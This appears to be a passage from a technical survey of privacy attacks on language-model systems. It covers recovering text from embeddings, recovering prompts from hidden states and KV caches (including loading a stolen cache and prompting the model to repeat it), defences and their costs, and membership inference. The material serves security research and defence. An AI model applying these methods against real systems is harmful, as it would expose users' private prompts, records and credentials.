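The two results for GTR-base differ much more. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from its embeddings, and Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9%. The later attack used five correction steps instead of 50 and no beam search. It was also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts. The figures for the commercial models therefore show what a modest attack achieves, and a more persistent attacker would probably do better.

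### What later attacks need

Vec2text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and it must query the embedding model again during the attack. The pairs are cheap to produce if the model is sold publicly. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents would cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices. Researchers have since looked for attacks that need less data or fewer queries.

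Some attacks query the embedding model without first training an inversion model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, in which an ordinary language model proposes texts and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. It works on any embedding model the attacker can query and recovers the key meaning of a text. Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues, 2026) also starts with no leaked data. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a language model writes candidate sentences, and the attacker embeds them with both a local model and the victim's. Each query yields a new pair of embeddings, which the attacker uses to keep improving a linear map between the two models' vector spaces. The map then helps to score further candidates.

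Chen and colleagues' ALGEN works the other way round, with a few leaked pairs and no queries. The attacker first trains a model to turn embeddings from the attacker's own embedding model back into text, which takes public data and about three hours on one GPU. All that remains is to convert the victim's embeddings into the attacker's format. ALGEN does this with a single matrix W, chosen so that the converted vectors of the leaked texts are as close as possible to the attacker's own vectors for the same texts:

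W minimises the sum over leaked pairs of ‖attacker's vector − victim's vector × W‖²

In a toy case, each embedding has two numbers. One leaked text has the vector (1, 0) in the victim's system and (0, 1) in the attacker's. Another has (0, 1) in the victim's and (−1, 0) in the attacker's. These two pairs determine W, the linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. A stolen vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6), which the attacker's model can decode. Real embedding spaces match only approximately, so more pairs help.

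With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 41 on Rouge-L for two of OpenAI's embedding models. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100. On the open models where Chen and colleagues compared the two methods, Vec2text scored below 20 with the same amount of data. They also stress that one leaked pair is enough for partial success, but the evidence is thin, since the score with one pair was about 10 and random vectors scored 7.

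*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) also describes an attack that doesn't query the victim's embedding model. The attacker uses leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, about 8,000 according to Chen and colleagues, to train an imitation of the model, then develops the attack on the imitation. Raelijohn and colleagues cite Rouge-L scores for the attack of 22 on one collection of OpenAI embeddings and 13 on another, so it recovers fragments rather than whole sentences.

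Both of these attacks still require leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement too. Its attacker has only a dump of vectors from an unknown embedding model and knows only that they represent, say, English text. The attacker embeds unrelated English texts with a familiar model, then trains a network called vec2vec to translate vectors from the unknown model's space into the familiar one's.

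Vec2vec has no pairs to learn from, so it is trained until a second network can't distinguish its translated vectors from genuine ones. This alone isn't enough, because the translation could map every contract to a recipe and still match the overall distribution of genuine vectors. The training therefore also requires that a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and that vectors close together before translation stay close.

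A translation counted as correct if the translated vector was closer to the correct vector in the familiar space than to any of about 8,000 others. On texts like those in the training data, 82% to 100% of vectors passed this test, depending on the pair of embedding models. Some of the best results are uninformative because a few of the models were so alike that the untranslated vectors already matched. Patient records were harder to match, with translation from a model called Granite to GTR finding the right record 60% of the time, and translation from GTR to a model called E5 only 1% of the time.

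After translating the vectors, the attacker must also decode them. Jha and colleagues claim enough accuracy to classify documents and infer attributes such as the topic of an email, which is much less than recovering the exact wording. In their main experiments they trained on a million vectors from each model, so the attack is better suited to a large stolen database than to a few stolen records.

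| Attack | Queries to the victim's embedding model | Leaked pairs of text and embedding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions for training, more during the attack | None, if queries are possible | Days of training per embedding model |
| ZSinvert | During the attack | None | Running a language model for each text |
| Zero2Text | During the attack | None | Running a language model for each text |
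| ALGEN | None | Up to 1,000 | A few hours of training, once |
| Transferable attack | None | About 8,000 | Training an imitation of the embedding model |
| vec2vec | None | None | A large number of stolen vectors |

The attacks that need the least information about the embedding model also recover the least text. A company that uses a popular embedding model should plan for attackers to use vec2text. If the company's model is private and it has leaked no pairs of texts and embeddings, an attacker can probably still learn what its documents are about.

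### How to judge an inversion test

Two papers can report similar success rates for attacks of very different strength, most often because they use different measures. A similarity score can be almost perfect even when the details an attacker wants are wrong. In the second round of the Nabo Gass example, the similarity had already reached 0.99, but the day of birth and the town were both wrong.

Measures based on meaning have the same weakness. Elaasar and Lopes also scored their results with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts. Every prose category scored above 87 out of 100, including those in which fewer than one in ten texts were recovered exactly. In one of their examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment. The recovered text has the right topic, which is all an attacker needs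 for some victims, but it is a different question. Exact match errs in the other direction, because even a missing comma counts as a complete failure.

A similarity score also needs a baseline, because a language model can write plausible text without the embedding, and some of its words will match the original by chance. Chen and colleagues fed random vectors through their attack and got Rouge-L scores between 7 and 12, so a score of 12 may mean the attack recovered nothing. Elaasar and Lopes ran no such check. Their exact matches are hard to explain by chance, but chance could account for part of their BERTScore.

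Text length matters at least as much. Against OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. It still got most of the words right in the longer passages, with a token F1 of 84. The attack also works best at the length it was trained for. When Seputis and Langerak gave 32-token passages to a version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, it recovered only 4.8% of them.

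Many databases store passages of several hundred tokens, and there is less evidence about how well these can be recovered. Ondov and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion weights to reconstruct abstracts of clinical trials, averaging 304 tokens, from their embeddings. The reconstructions had a similarity of 0.87 to the originals, against 0.70 for the published vec2text model. The best version of vec2text reached 0.82, but it had the easier task of inverting a separate embedding for each section of the abstract. These figures suggest that an attacker could learn what a trial was about. They don't show whether the attacker would get the number of patients or the dose right, and the Nabo Gass example is a reason not to assume so.

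Attacks also score higher when they are tested on texts like those they were trained on. Vec2text did worse on most collections it had not seen in training, though partly because their texts were longer. Seputis and Langerak got lower scores on several collections when they tried to reproduce these results, for example a BLEU score of 58 instead of 81 on a set of short news texts. (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, again from 0 to 100.) They suspect the gap comes from differences in model versions and in the number of texts tested, which was as low as 90 in some of the original tests.

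For privacy, the most informative measure is how many names and numbers an attack recovers. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens each, in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with invented ones. The attack recovered 89% of full names, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. It garbled some of the other names, turning "Arntson" into "Arpson". ALGEN did far worse on such details. Against OpenAI's embeddings, its named-entity scores were 34 out of 100 for organisations, 14 for dates and 15 for plain numbers. It therefore reveals a document's subject much more reliably than its details.

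Passwords are an extreme case because they have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Seputis and Langerak embedded passwords from a 2015 leak with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Without any training on passwords, Vec2text recovered 36% of the weak ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings, and Seputis and Langerak could not explain why.

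### Defences and what they cost

A useful defence must make text harder to recover without spoiling the search that the database exists for. The simplest candidate is to add a random error to every number before storing the vector:

stored vector = embedding + λ × random vector

Each entry of the random vector comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. If the embedding and the search query both have length 1, the noise typically changes their similarity by about λ. With λ = 0.01, a document that scored 0.80 will typically score between 0.79 and 0.81, and the ranking of results hardly changes. The stored vector itself moves much further because the errors in all its numbers combine. With 768 numbers, it moves about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. This harms vec2text, which depends on small differences between whole vectors.

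The measurements fit this reasoning. Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base embeddings and measured search quality with nDCG@10, which scores how well the first ten results match the relevant documents (1 is perfect). At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2% on average, while vec2text's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working, and nDCG@10 on one large collection fell from 0.647 to zero. Seputis and Langerak found the same pattern on five collections.

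Noise that stops vec2text does not necessarily stop other attacks. When Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on the same embedding model with the same λ of 0.01, its Rouge-L score fell only from 37 to 34. ALGEN recovers a rough version of the text even without noise, and small errors apparently do little to change it. Raising λ to 0.05 reduced the score to 22, but it also reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings from 60.5% to 46.5%. Moreover, vec2text had been trained on clean vectors. An attacker who expects noise can train on noisy ones, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this might recover more text.

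Differential privacy chooses the noise so as to give a mathematical guarantee. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, a parameter ε limits how much the stored vector can reveal about which of two texts produced it:

P(stored vector | text A) ≤ e^(ε × distance between A and B) × P(stored vector | text B)

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 12, the probabilities that two embeddings 0.1 apart produce the same noisy output can differ by a factor of at most 3.3. At a distance of 1, the limit is about 163,000, so the guarantee does much more to hide which of two similar texts was embedded than which of two unrelated ones.

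With differential privacy, ALGEN's Rouge-L score was between 11 and 13 at every setting. Random vectors scored 12, so the attack was recovering nothing. Chen and colleagues still judge this defence inadequate, along with the others they tried, because ALGEN kept more than 25% of its original score, but random vectors score about the same. At ε = 12, classification also stayed almost as accurate as on the unprotected embeddings, which makes this the best result for any defence in their tests. However, they tested it against only one attack and did not measure search, which depends on finer distinctions than sorting texts into two or three classes.

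Another defense is to scramble every vector in the same way, either by shuffling the order of its numbers or by multiplying it by a secret matrix. Shuffling leaves all similarities unchanged, so search works as before. But ALGEN learns a linear map from leaked pairs, and scrambling only changes which map it has to learn. On GTR-base, its score fell from 37 to 31 with shuffling and to 36 with the matrix. An attacker without pairs would find scrambled vectors harder to read, although vec2vec might still work on them because it relies on the geometry that scrambling preserves.

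Quantisation stores each number with less precision, which also saves space. Seputis and Langerak rounded GTR-base embeddings to 8 bits per number, or about 256 possible values. Search quality fell by at most 2% on the five collections, while vec2text's BLEU score fell by between 24% and 68%. Unlike noise, rounding needs no tuning, but it is predictable, so an attacker can round the training vectors in the same way. Seputis and Langerak mention this possibility but did not test it. Until somebody does, quantisation deserves little trust against an attacker who knows about it.

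| Defence (on GTR-base) | Attack | Text recovery, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | vec2text | BLEU falls to 13% of its original value | Search quality falls by about 2% |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | ALGEN | Rouge-L 37 → 34 | Classification 60.5% → 60.5% |
| Noise, λ = 0.05 | ALGEN | Rouge-L 37 → 22 | Classification 60.5% → 46.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 12 | ALGEN | Rouge-L 37 → 11 (random: 12) | Classification almost unchanged |
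| Shuffling | ALGEN | Rouge-L 37 → 31 | Classification 60.5% → 60.5% |
| Secret matrix | ALGEN | Rouge-L 37 → 36 | Classification 60.5% → 53.5% |
| 8-bit rounding (debate texts) | vec2text | BLEU 59 → 19 | nDCG@10 0.281 → 0.281 |

The classification figures are rough. Each comes from 200 texts, so chance can move it by about seven points.

Access control leaves the vectors unchanged, so it doesn't reduce search quality. Morris and colleagues recommend treating embeddings with the same precautions as raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes advise access rules and retention periods that suit the source text. For example, the embedding of a medical record should have the same permissions, logging and deletion date as the record, and whoever deletes a document should also delete its vector, including from backups. None of these studies measured how well such rules work. The rules also cannot protect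 a company from the host of its vector database, which needs the vectors to run the search. A company that doesn't trust its host with the documents has to either run the database itself or alter the vectors before sending them. If it alters them, it has to test the defence on its own search tasks and against an attacker who knows the method.

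## Recovering prompts from hidden states and caches

Hidden states and KV caches store separate values for every token, so they give an attacker much more information than a single embedding does. Researchers who also had the model's weights have recovered short prompts exactly, and most of the words in prompts of several thousand tokens.

### Where hidden states leave the user's control

Split inference is often meant to keep the text on the user's device, but the server still receives the hidden states. Other systems divide a model that is too large for one machine among several servers, so each server receives hidden states from the one before it. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) note in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that outside auditors may also receive hidden states to help detect false statements and jailbreaks, and that an auditor who keeps copies can try to recover the prompts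 later.

Providers move KV caches mainly because of their size. According to Noor and colleagues, the cache for a long conversation or document can take up tens of gigabytes of scarce GPU memory, so providers move some caches to cheaper storage. Some also process the prompt on one machine and generate the reply on another, and send the cache between them. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that services encrypt the connection to the user but almost always store and transmit the cache unencrypted, because encryption would slow down replies. The cache can also be exposed in services built on trusted hardware, meaning processors that hide part of their memory even from the machine's owner. These services gain speed by placing the cache outside the protected memory, where the cloud company can read it.

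Caches that customers share also leak information through timing, since a faster reply suggests that someone else has already sent the same text. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CachePrune*, the timing reveals only this reuse, not the activations.

### Why different prompts leave different hidden states

Some steps inside a layer, taken on their own, discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives almost the same output for a vector and for twice that vector. If two prompts produced the same hidden state, nobody could tell from that state which one the user had typed.

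Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under certain conditions this has probability zero. Write r(s) for the hidden state that prompt s produces after the last layer at its last token. The theorem states that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is injective. The theorem applies to models that have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, and in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out kinks and jumps. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a normal distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

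The proof begins with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one choice of weights for which the two states differ rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass the token embedding straight through make the states differ. If the prompts differ earlier, an attention head can separate the states by attending almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. For randomly drawn weights, the probability of a collision, in which two prompts share a state, is therefore zero.

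Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A gradient step stretches and bends the space of possible weights but, except on a set with zero volume, never flattens it, so training has zero probability of moving the weights onto the set where collisions occur.

They also looked for collisions in six language models and found none. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other texts, compared about 5 billion pairs of last states, and counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts grew from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.620 after the last. In a harder test on two of the models, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. By their count, this gave over 343 billion pairs per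 model, again without a collision.

The theorem does not cover every model. Someone who builds a model by hand can give two tokens the same embedding, and swapping one for the other then leaves the hidden states unchanged. Quantised weights also fall outside the theorem, although 4-bit and 8-bit versions of several models showed no collisions either. The theorem covers training by plain gradient descent, with or without random batches, but developers usually train large models with adaptive methods such as Adam, so for those models the tests are more relevant evidence than the proof.

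The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. In gpt-oss, a hidden state consists of 2,880 numbers at 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2⁴⁶⁰⁸⁰ values. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length exceeds about 2,620 tokens, so some of them must share a last state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and two meaningful texts may never share a last state in practice. An attacker who has the states at every position avoids this problem, because the amount of data grows with the prompt.

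### How SipIt recovers a prompt

Injectivity alone doesn't make recovery easy. An encrypted file also determines its original exactly, but recovering the original without the key is impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, is fast because a hidden state depends only on the token at its own position and the tokens before it, so an attacker can confirm each token before looking for the next.

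Suppose a model knows only the words "yes", "no" and "maybe", and its hidden states have two numbers. A user has typed "no maybe". The attacker has the weights and the leaked states, which are (0.2, 0.9) for the first position and (0.7, −0.4) for the second. The attacker runs each candidate word through the model and compares the result (all figures invented):

| Position | Words recovered so far | Candidate | Computed state | Leaked state | Match |
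|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | yes | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | no |
| 1 | none | no | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.4) | no |
| 2 | no | no | (−0.1, 0.6) | (0.7, −0.4) | no |
| 2 | no | maybe | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.7, −0.4) | yes |

In general, the attack needs at most one check per vocabulary entry at each position. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most 1,000,000 checks (20 × 50,000). Trying whole sequences instead could take up to 50,000²⁰ checks, or about 10⁹⁴.

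SipIt usually needs far fewer checks because it uses gradients, which measure how changing the input would affect the mismatch, to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including some made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of two larger models, taking 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral-7B and 549 for Llama-3.1-8B. SipIt still recovers the correct tokens from leaked states with small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

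The attacker needs the weights, the layer number and the states at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. Without the earlier states, the attacker cannot confirm the prompt one token at a time. An embedding made from the last position's hidden state poses much the same problem, which helps explain why methods such as vec2text do worse on longer texts.

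In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had already recovered prompts almost perfectly from the hidden states of several open-weight models. Nikolaou and colleagues say that this earlier attack also works token by token, using a language model to rank the candidates. They say it must score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token and does not guarantee that it will recover the prompt.

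*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) later tested a variant that gradually adjusts an input vector until the model's last-layer state matches the leaked one, then looks for the nearest token. On ten-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidates, it recovered 97.5%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a comparable set and ran at least 27 times faster.

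The variant lets an attacker tell whether a recovery worked without knowing the original prompt. After choosing a token, the attacker can run it through the model and measure the remaining mismatch. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for failed ones. Most errors were common words such as "the" and "and", whose token embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits, which are usually the sensitive parts, were easier to recover.

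### Long prompts and middle layers

Dong and colleagues search for all the tokens at once. Their attack starts with a placeholder vector at each position and adjusts the vectors until the model produces states close to the leaked ones. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. In deeper layers, the gradients became very large and the search failed. They solved this by writing each vector as a weighted mix of fixed patterns from the token-embedding table and limiting each pattern's weight.

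They tested both versions on Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens:

| Layer | Version | Exact matches | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct search | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | Mix of patterns | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | Mix of patterns | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | Mix of patterns | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | Mix of patterns | 4% | 56 |

The search method limits recovery here, so the decline does not mean that the deeper layers contain less of the prompt. SipIt recovered prompts perfectly from other models, with run times that rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

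Dong and colleagues tested longer prompts by attacking layer 16 of Llama-3 8B. They used the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections, two of health questions and two of programming tasks. With the best settings, the average token F1 was 97 and 98 for the health collections and 92 and 95 for the programming collections. A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens scored 87. The attack recovered no prompt exactly, but it preserved the word order, and its errors, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", often wouldn't matter to an attacker.

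These scores depend heavily on the settings, and a poor choice gave a score of only 50 on one programming collection. An attacker can't compare the result with the original prompt, but could try several settings and keep the text that best reproduces the leaked states. The scores also depend on the model. The attack recovered 64% and 50% of the long programming prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder. Dong and colleagues suspect that a difference in the attention blocks is the cause, but they did not test this. A 70-billion-weight Llama was also vulnerable, though attacking it took seven times as long and used ten times the memory.

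The search does much worse without the exact weights. When Dong and colleagues attacked fine-tuned or updated relatives of Llama-3 using an imitation built from the original model, the token F1 was at most 43. Training a separate model, T5, to translate hidden states into text worked better. This attack doesn't require the weights, only hidden states for the attacker's own texts. T5 exactly recovered 61% of short prompts that resembled its training data, but 13% of longer prompts from another collection. After training on general requests, it also did well on mental-health messages but poorly on code. An outside auditor who knows roughly what a service's users write about could mount this attack.

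### Three attacks on the KV cache

Luo and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The simplest one reverses the calculation that produced a key or value. Leaving out the rotation that marks the token's position, which the attacker can undo, a key is

key = attention input × key weights

In the first layer, the attention input is a rescaled token embedding. An attacker who multiplies a cached key by the inverse of the key weight matrix recovers that input and can look up the token. In deeper layers, the same calculation returns a hidden state that mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the attacker can't look it up in the embedding table.

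The attack also needs a square matrix, which older models such as LLaMA-7B have. Newer models use shorter keys to save memory, so their matrices are not square. For example, gpt-oss turns an input of 2,880 numbers into keys totalling 512 numbers, which gives the attacker 512 equations for 2,880 unknowns. Least squares, a standard way to find an approximate solution, still worked on one small modern model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, but not on the larger ones.

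The matching attack avoids both problems. Like SipIt, it computes the cache entry for each candidate token and looks for the one that fits the leaked entry. It works with the cache of a single layer. To save time, it tries likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and accepts a candidate whose distance from the leaked entry is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. A wrong token occasionally passes this test, and every later comparison then starts from a false prefix. An attacker who can submit known prompts and observe their caches can set a better threshold, which removes almost all the errors.

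In the third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The model treats the cache as the earlier conversation and often restates it. This attack takes only one run, but it requires the cache from every layer and recovers the wording less exactly.

The table gives Rouge-L scores from 0 to 100. The first two attacks have three scores, for the first, middle and last layers.

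| Leaked cache from | Attacker's weights | Reversing the calculation | Matching, tuned threshold | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Same model | 100 / 4 / 6 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 69 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Same model | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original, before fine-tuning | 0 / 0 / 0 | 87 / 12 / 48 | 42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 4 / 6 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 2 |

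Luo and colleagues conclude that the matching attack remains highly effective on fine-tuned models. That holds for the first layer, but the middle-layer score of 12 isn't far above the scores of the failed attacks in the last row. Secret fine-tuning might therefore hinder someone who has stolen only part of a cache. It doesn't protect against the company that hosts the model, which already has the weights.

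### What the defences cost

Adding noise is less useful here than for embeddings because a server has to pass the noisy hidden states through many more layers, whereas a vector database only has to rank similar vectors. In tests by Dong and colleagues, noise on the token embeddings lowered Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to below 40% (guessing would score 25%), while T5 still recovered almost as much text as before. Noise on the hidden states gave no better trade-off between accuracy and privacy. It did stop the search-based attack, so a defender who tested only that attack would have overestimated the protection.

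Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits hardly affected recovery. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero, reduced the model's performance to chance, but the recovered texts still scored above 70 for similarity to the originals. That score overstates the recovery, since an older attack scored 44 on the same measure without recovering any correct tokens.

Shuffling the numbers in each hidden state takes little computation, and the server can still use them. *PermLLM* (2024) takes this approach and counts more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orderings for part of its data, though it acknowledges that its security isn't provable. The number of orderings gives little protection if the attacker can compute the hidden state for each candidate token. Shuffling doesn't change the values themselves, so the attacker can sort the values in the shuffled state and in each candidate's state, then compare them without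 finding the original order. Thomas and colleagues report that their attack stayed effective against several shuffling and noise defences. In *Cascade*, they propose dividing the tokens among several parties instead, which helps only if those parties don't pool what they receive.

KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose, combines shuffling with secret matrices. For a block of keys K, the system stores

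K′ = S P (K + A) M

where S and M are secret invertible matrices, A is a secret mask, and P puts the rows in a new random order for each block. A system that knows the secrets can remove the disguise before computing attention. Without the shuffling, an attacker could submit chosen prompts, subtract one stored result from another and solve for S and M. The order of the rows makes no difference to the model's output, because each key already carries its position.

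The table compares the defences on LLaMA-3.2-1B, with processing times from LLaMA-3.1-8B. SQuAD is a test of reading comprehension.

| Defence | Matching attack, best Rouge-L | SQuAD score | Added time per gigabyte of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 45.7 | none |
| Noise (differential privacy, ε = 10⁸) | 99 | 25.8 | 5 ms |
| KV-Cloak | 0 | 45.8 | 15 ms |
| AES encryption | Not tested; unreadable without the key | Unchanged | 3,021 ms |

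KV-Cloak has by far the best results, but only its developers have tested it, and against attacks they designed. Its security also depends on the block size. Luo and colleagues estimate that finding the secrets takes (b²d + bd²) × b! steps, for blocks of b tokens and keys of d numbers. Their accuracy tests used b = 16, and with d = 128 the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need roughly 17 hours. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so a real attack could take much longer, but blocks of 16 still look too small against a determined attacker. With 32 tokens, the number of possible orderings (b!) rises to about 10³⁵, which makes the search infeasible.

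Ordinary encryption is probably faster than the AES figure suggests. The figure works out to a third of a gigabyte per second, in a test without specially written GPU code, while processors with built-in AES instructions can often encrypt several gigabytes per second. Encryption may be fast enough for a cache that mostly sits in storage, but it can't protect hidden states from a server that has to compute with them. Some cryptographic methods allow computation on data that remains secret, but Pal, Choi and colleagues, in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, judge one family of them, secure multi-party computation, too slow for modern models. Dong and colleagues say the same of homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers.

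Dong and colleagues therefore recommend trusted hardware, such as the protected modes of AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which hides the computation without changing its result. They did not measure its speed or test it against attacks. Every machine that handles the hidden states needs this protection, and a provider can lose the benefit by keeping caches outside the protected memory, as Luo and colleagues describe. Someone assessing such a service should ask where the cache goes during and after a conversation, and whether it is encrypted whenever it leaves the protected memory.

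## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a text that the tester already has, whereas inversion attacks recover text that the attacker has never seen. A membership inference result can be sensitive even though it reveals no new text. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of HIV patients, anyone who can show that a particular record was in the training data learns that the patient has HIV.

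Privacy auditors test whether a text was in the training data to measure how much a model reveals about that data, or to check whether a developer has removed a deleted text's influence on the model. Authors and publishers want evidence that a company used their work without permission. People who compare models need to know whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Attackers may use the test to target individuals or to pick out genuine training text from a model's outputs. Auditors can average results over thousands of texts, so they can tolerate more errors on individual texts than a publisher who has to prove in court that a particular work was used.

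### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some source of texts and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a text from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh text from the same source.
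3. The adversary receives the text and can query the model. The adversary can also draw other texts from the source.
4. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

Members and non-members come from the same source, so an adversary who ignores the model wins half the time on average. Any success beyond that must come from information in the model. If the two groups differ in some other way, such as their dates, the adversary could use that difference to win more often without using the model.

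### From the loss to the likelihood ratio

The simplest test guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This test easily mistakes predictable texts for training data, such as a standard software licence, which has a low loss in almost any model. It can also miss an unusual poem that was in the training data, because the model's loss on it may still be high.

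Carlini and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an image classifier. The loss test was correct 60% of the time overall. Of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Of the 1% with the highest losses, none were members. The test could therefore rule images out but could not identify any members with confidence.

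Some attacks try to correct for predictability with little computation. One, called Zlib, divides the loss by the size of the text after file compression. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, and a third method compares the loss with that of another language model. Attackers who have the model's weights can also use gradients, activations or attention.

Carlini and colleagues propose a more thorough correction, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and records each one's loss on the text. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to each group of losses and computes

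Λ = p(observed loss | trained with the text) / p(observed loss | trained without the text)

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, setting a threshold on this ratio identifies the most training texts for a given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it uses a single loss instead of the whole model and assumes that the losses follow a normal distribution.

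Suppose the loss on a text averages 2.0 in reference models trained with it and 2.3 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The model under test has a loss of 2.05. That is 0.25 standard deviations above the first average and 1.25 below the second, so

Λ = e^(−0.25²/2) / e^(−1.25²/2) = e^0.75 ≈ 2.1

The observed loss is about 2.1 times as likely if the developer trained on the text as if it did not. The probability that the text was in the training data also depends on how likely that was beforehand. If 1% of the candidate texts are members, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 2.1 to 99, a probability of about 2.1%. To reach 50%, the tester would need a likelihood ratio of 99, which requires a loss of about 1.54. Only about one member in a hundred would have a loss that low.

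### Why a good average can hide a weak test

Most papers summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. If every text had the two loss distributions in the example, the AUC would be 0.86. Even with an AUC this high, most of the texts a test flags can be non-members. Suppose a tester examines 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members, and sets the threshold so that 1% of non-members fall below it. The test flags about 20 members and 99 non-members, so about five out of six flagged texts were not in the training data.

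The most important measure of a test is its true-positive rate (the share of members it finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. To show why average accuracy is misleading, they compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of the people it identifies, while the second is useless.

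AUC has a related weakness, since it counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, where the test flags more than half of all non-members. The loss test found no members on the image classifier at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

### A strong attack on language models

LiRA requires training reference models, each of which takes about as much compute as the model under test. For years, researchers therefore tested language models with attacks that needed less compute, and these often did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little about their training data.

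Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on C4, a public collection of web text. For each experiment, the researchers fixed a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it, so every text was in the training data of some models but not others. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling the number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

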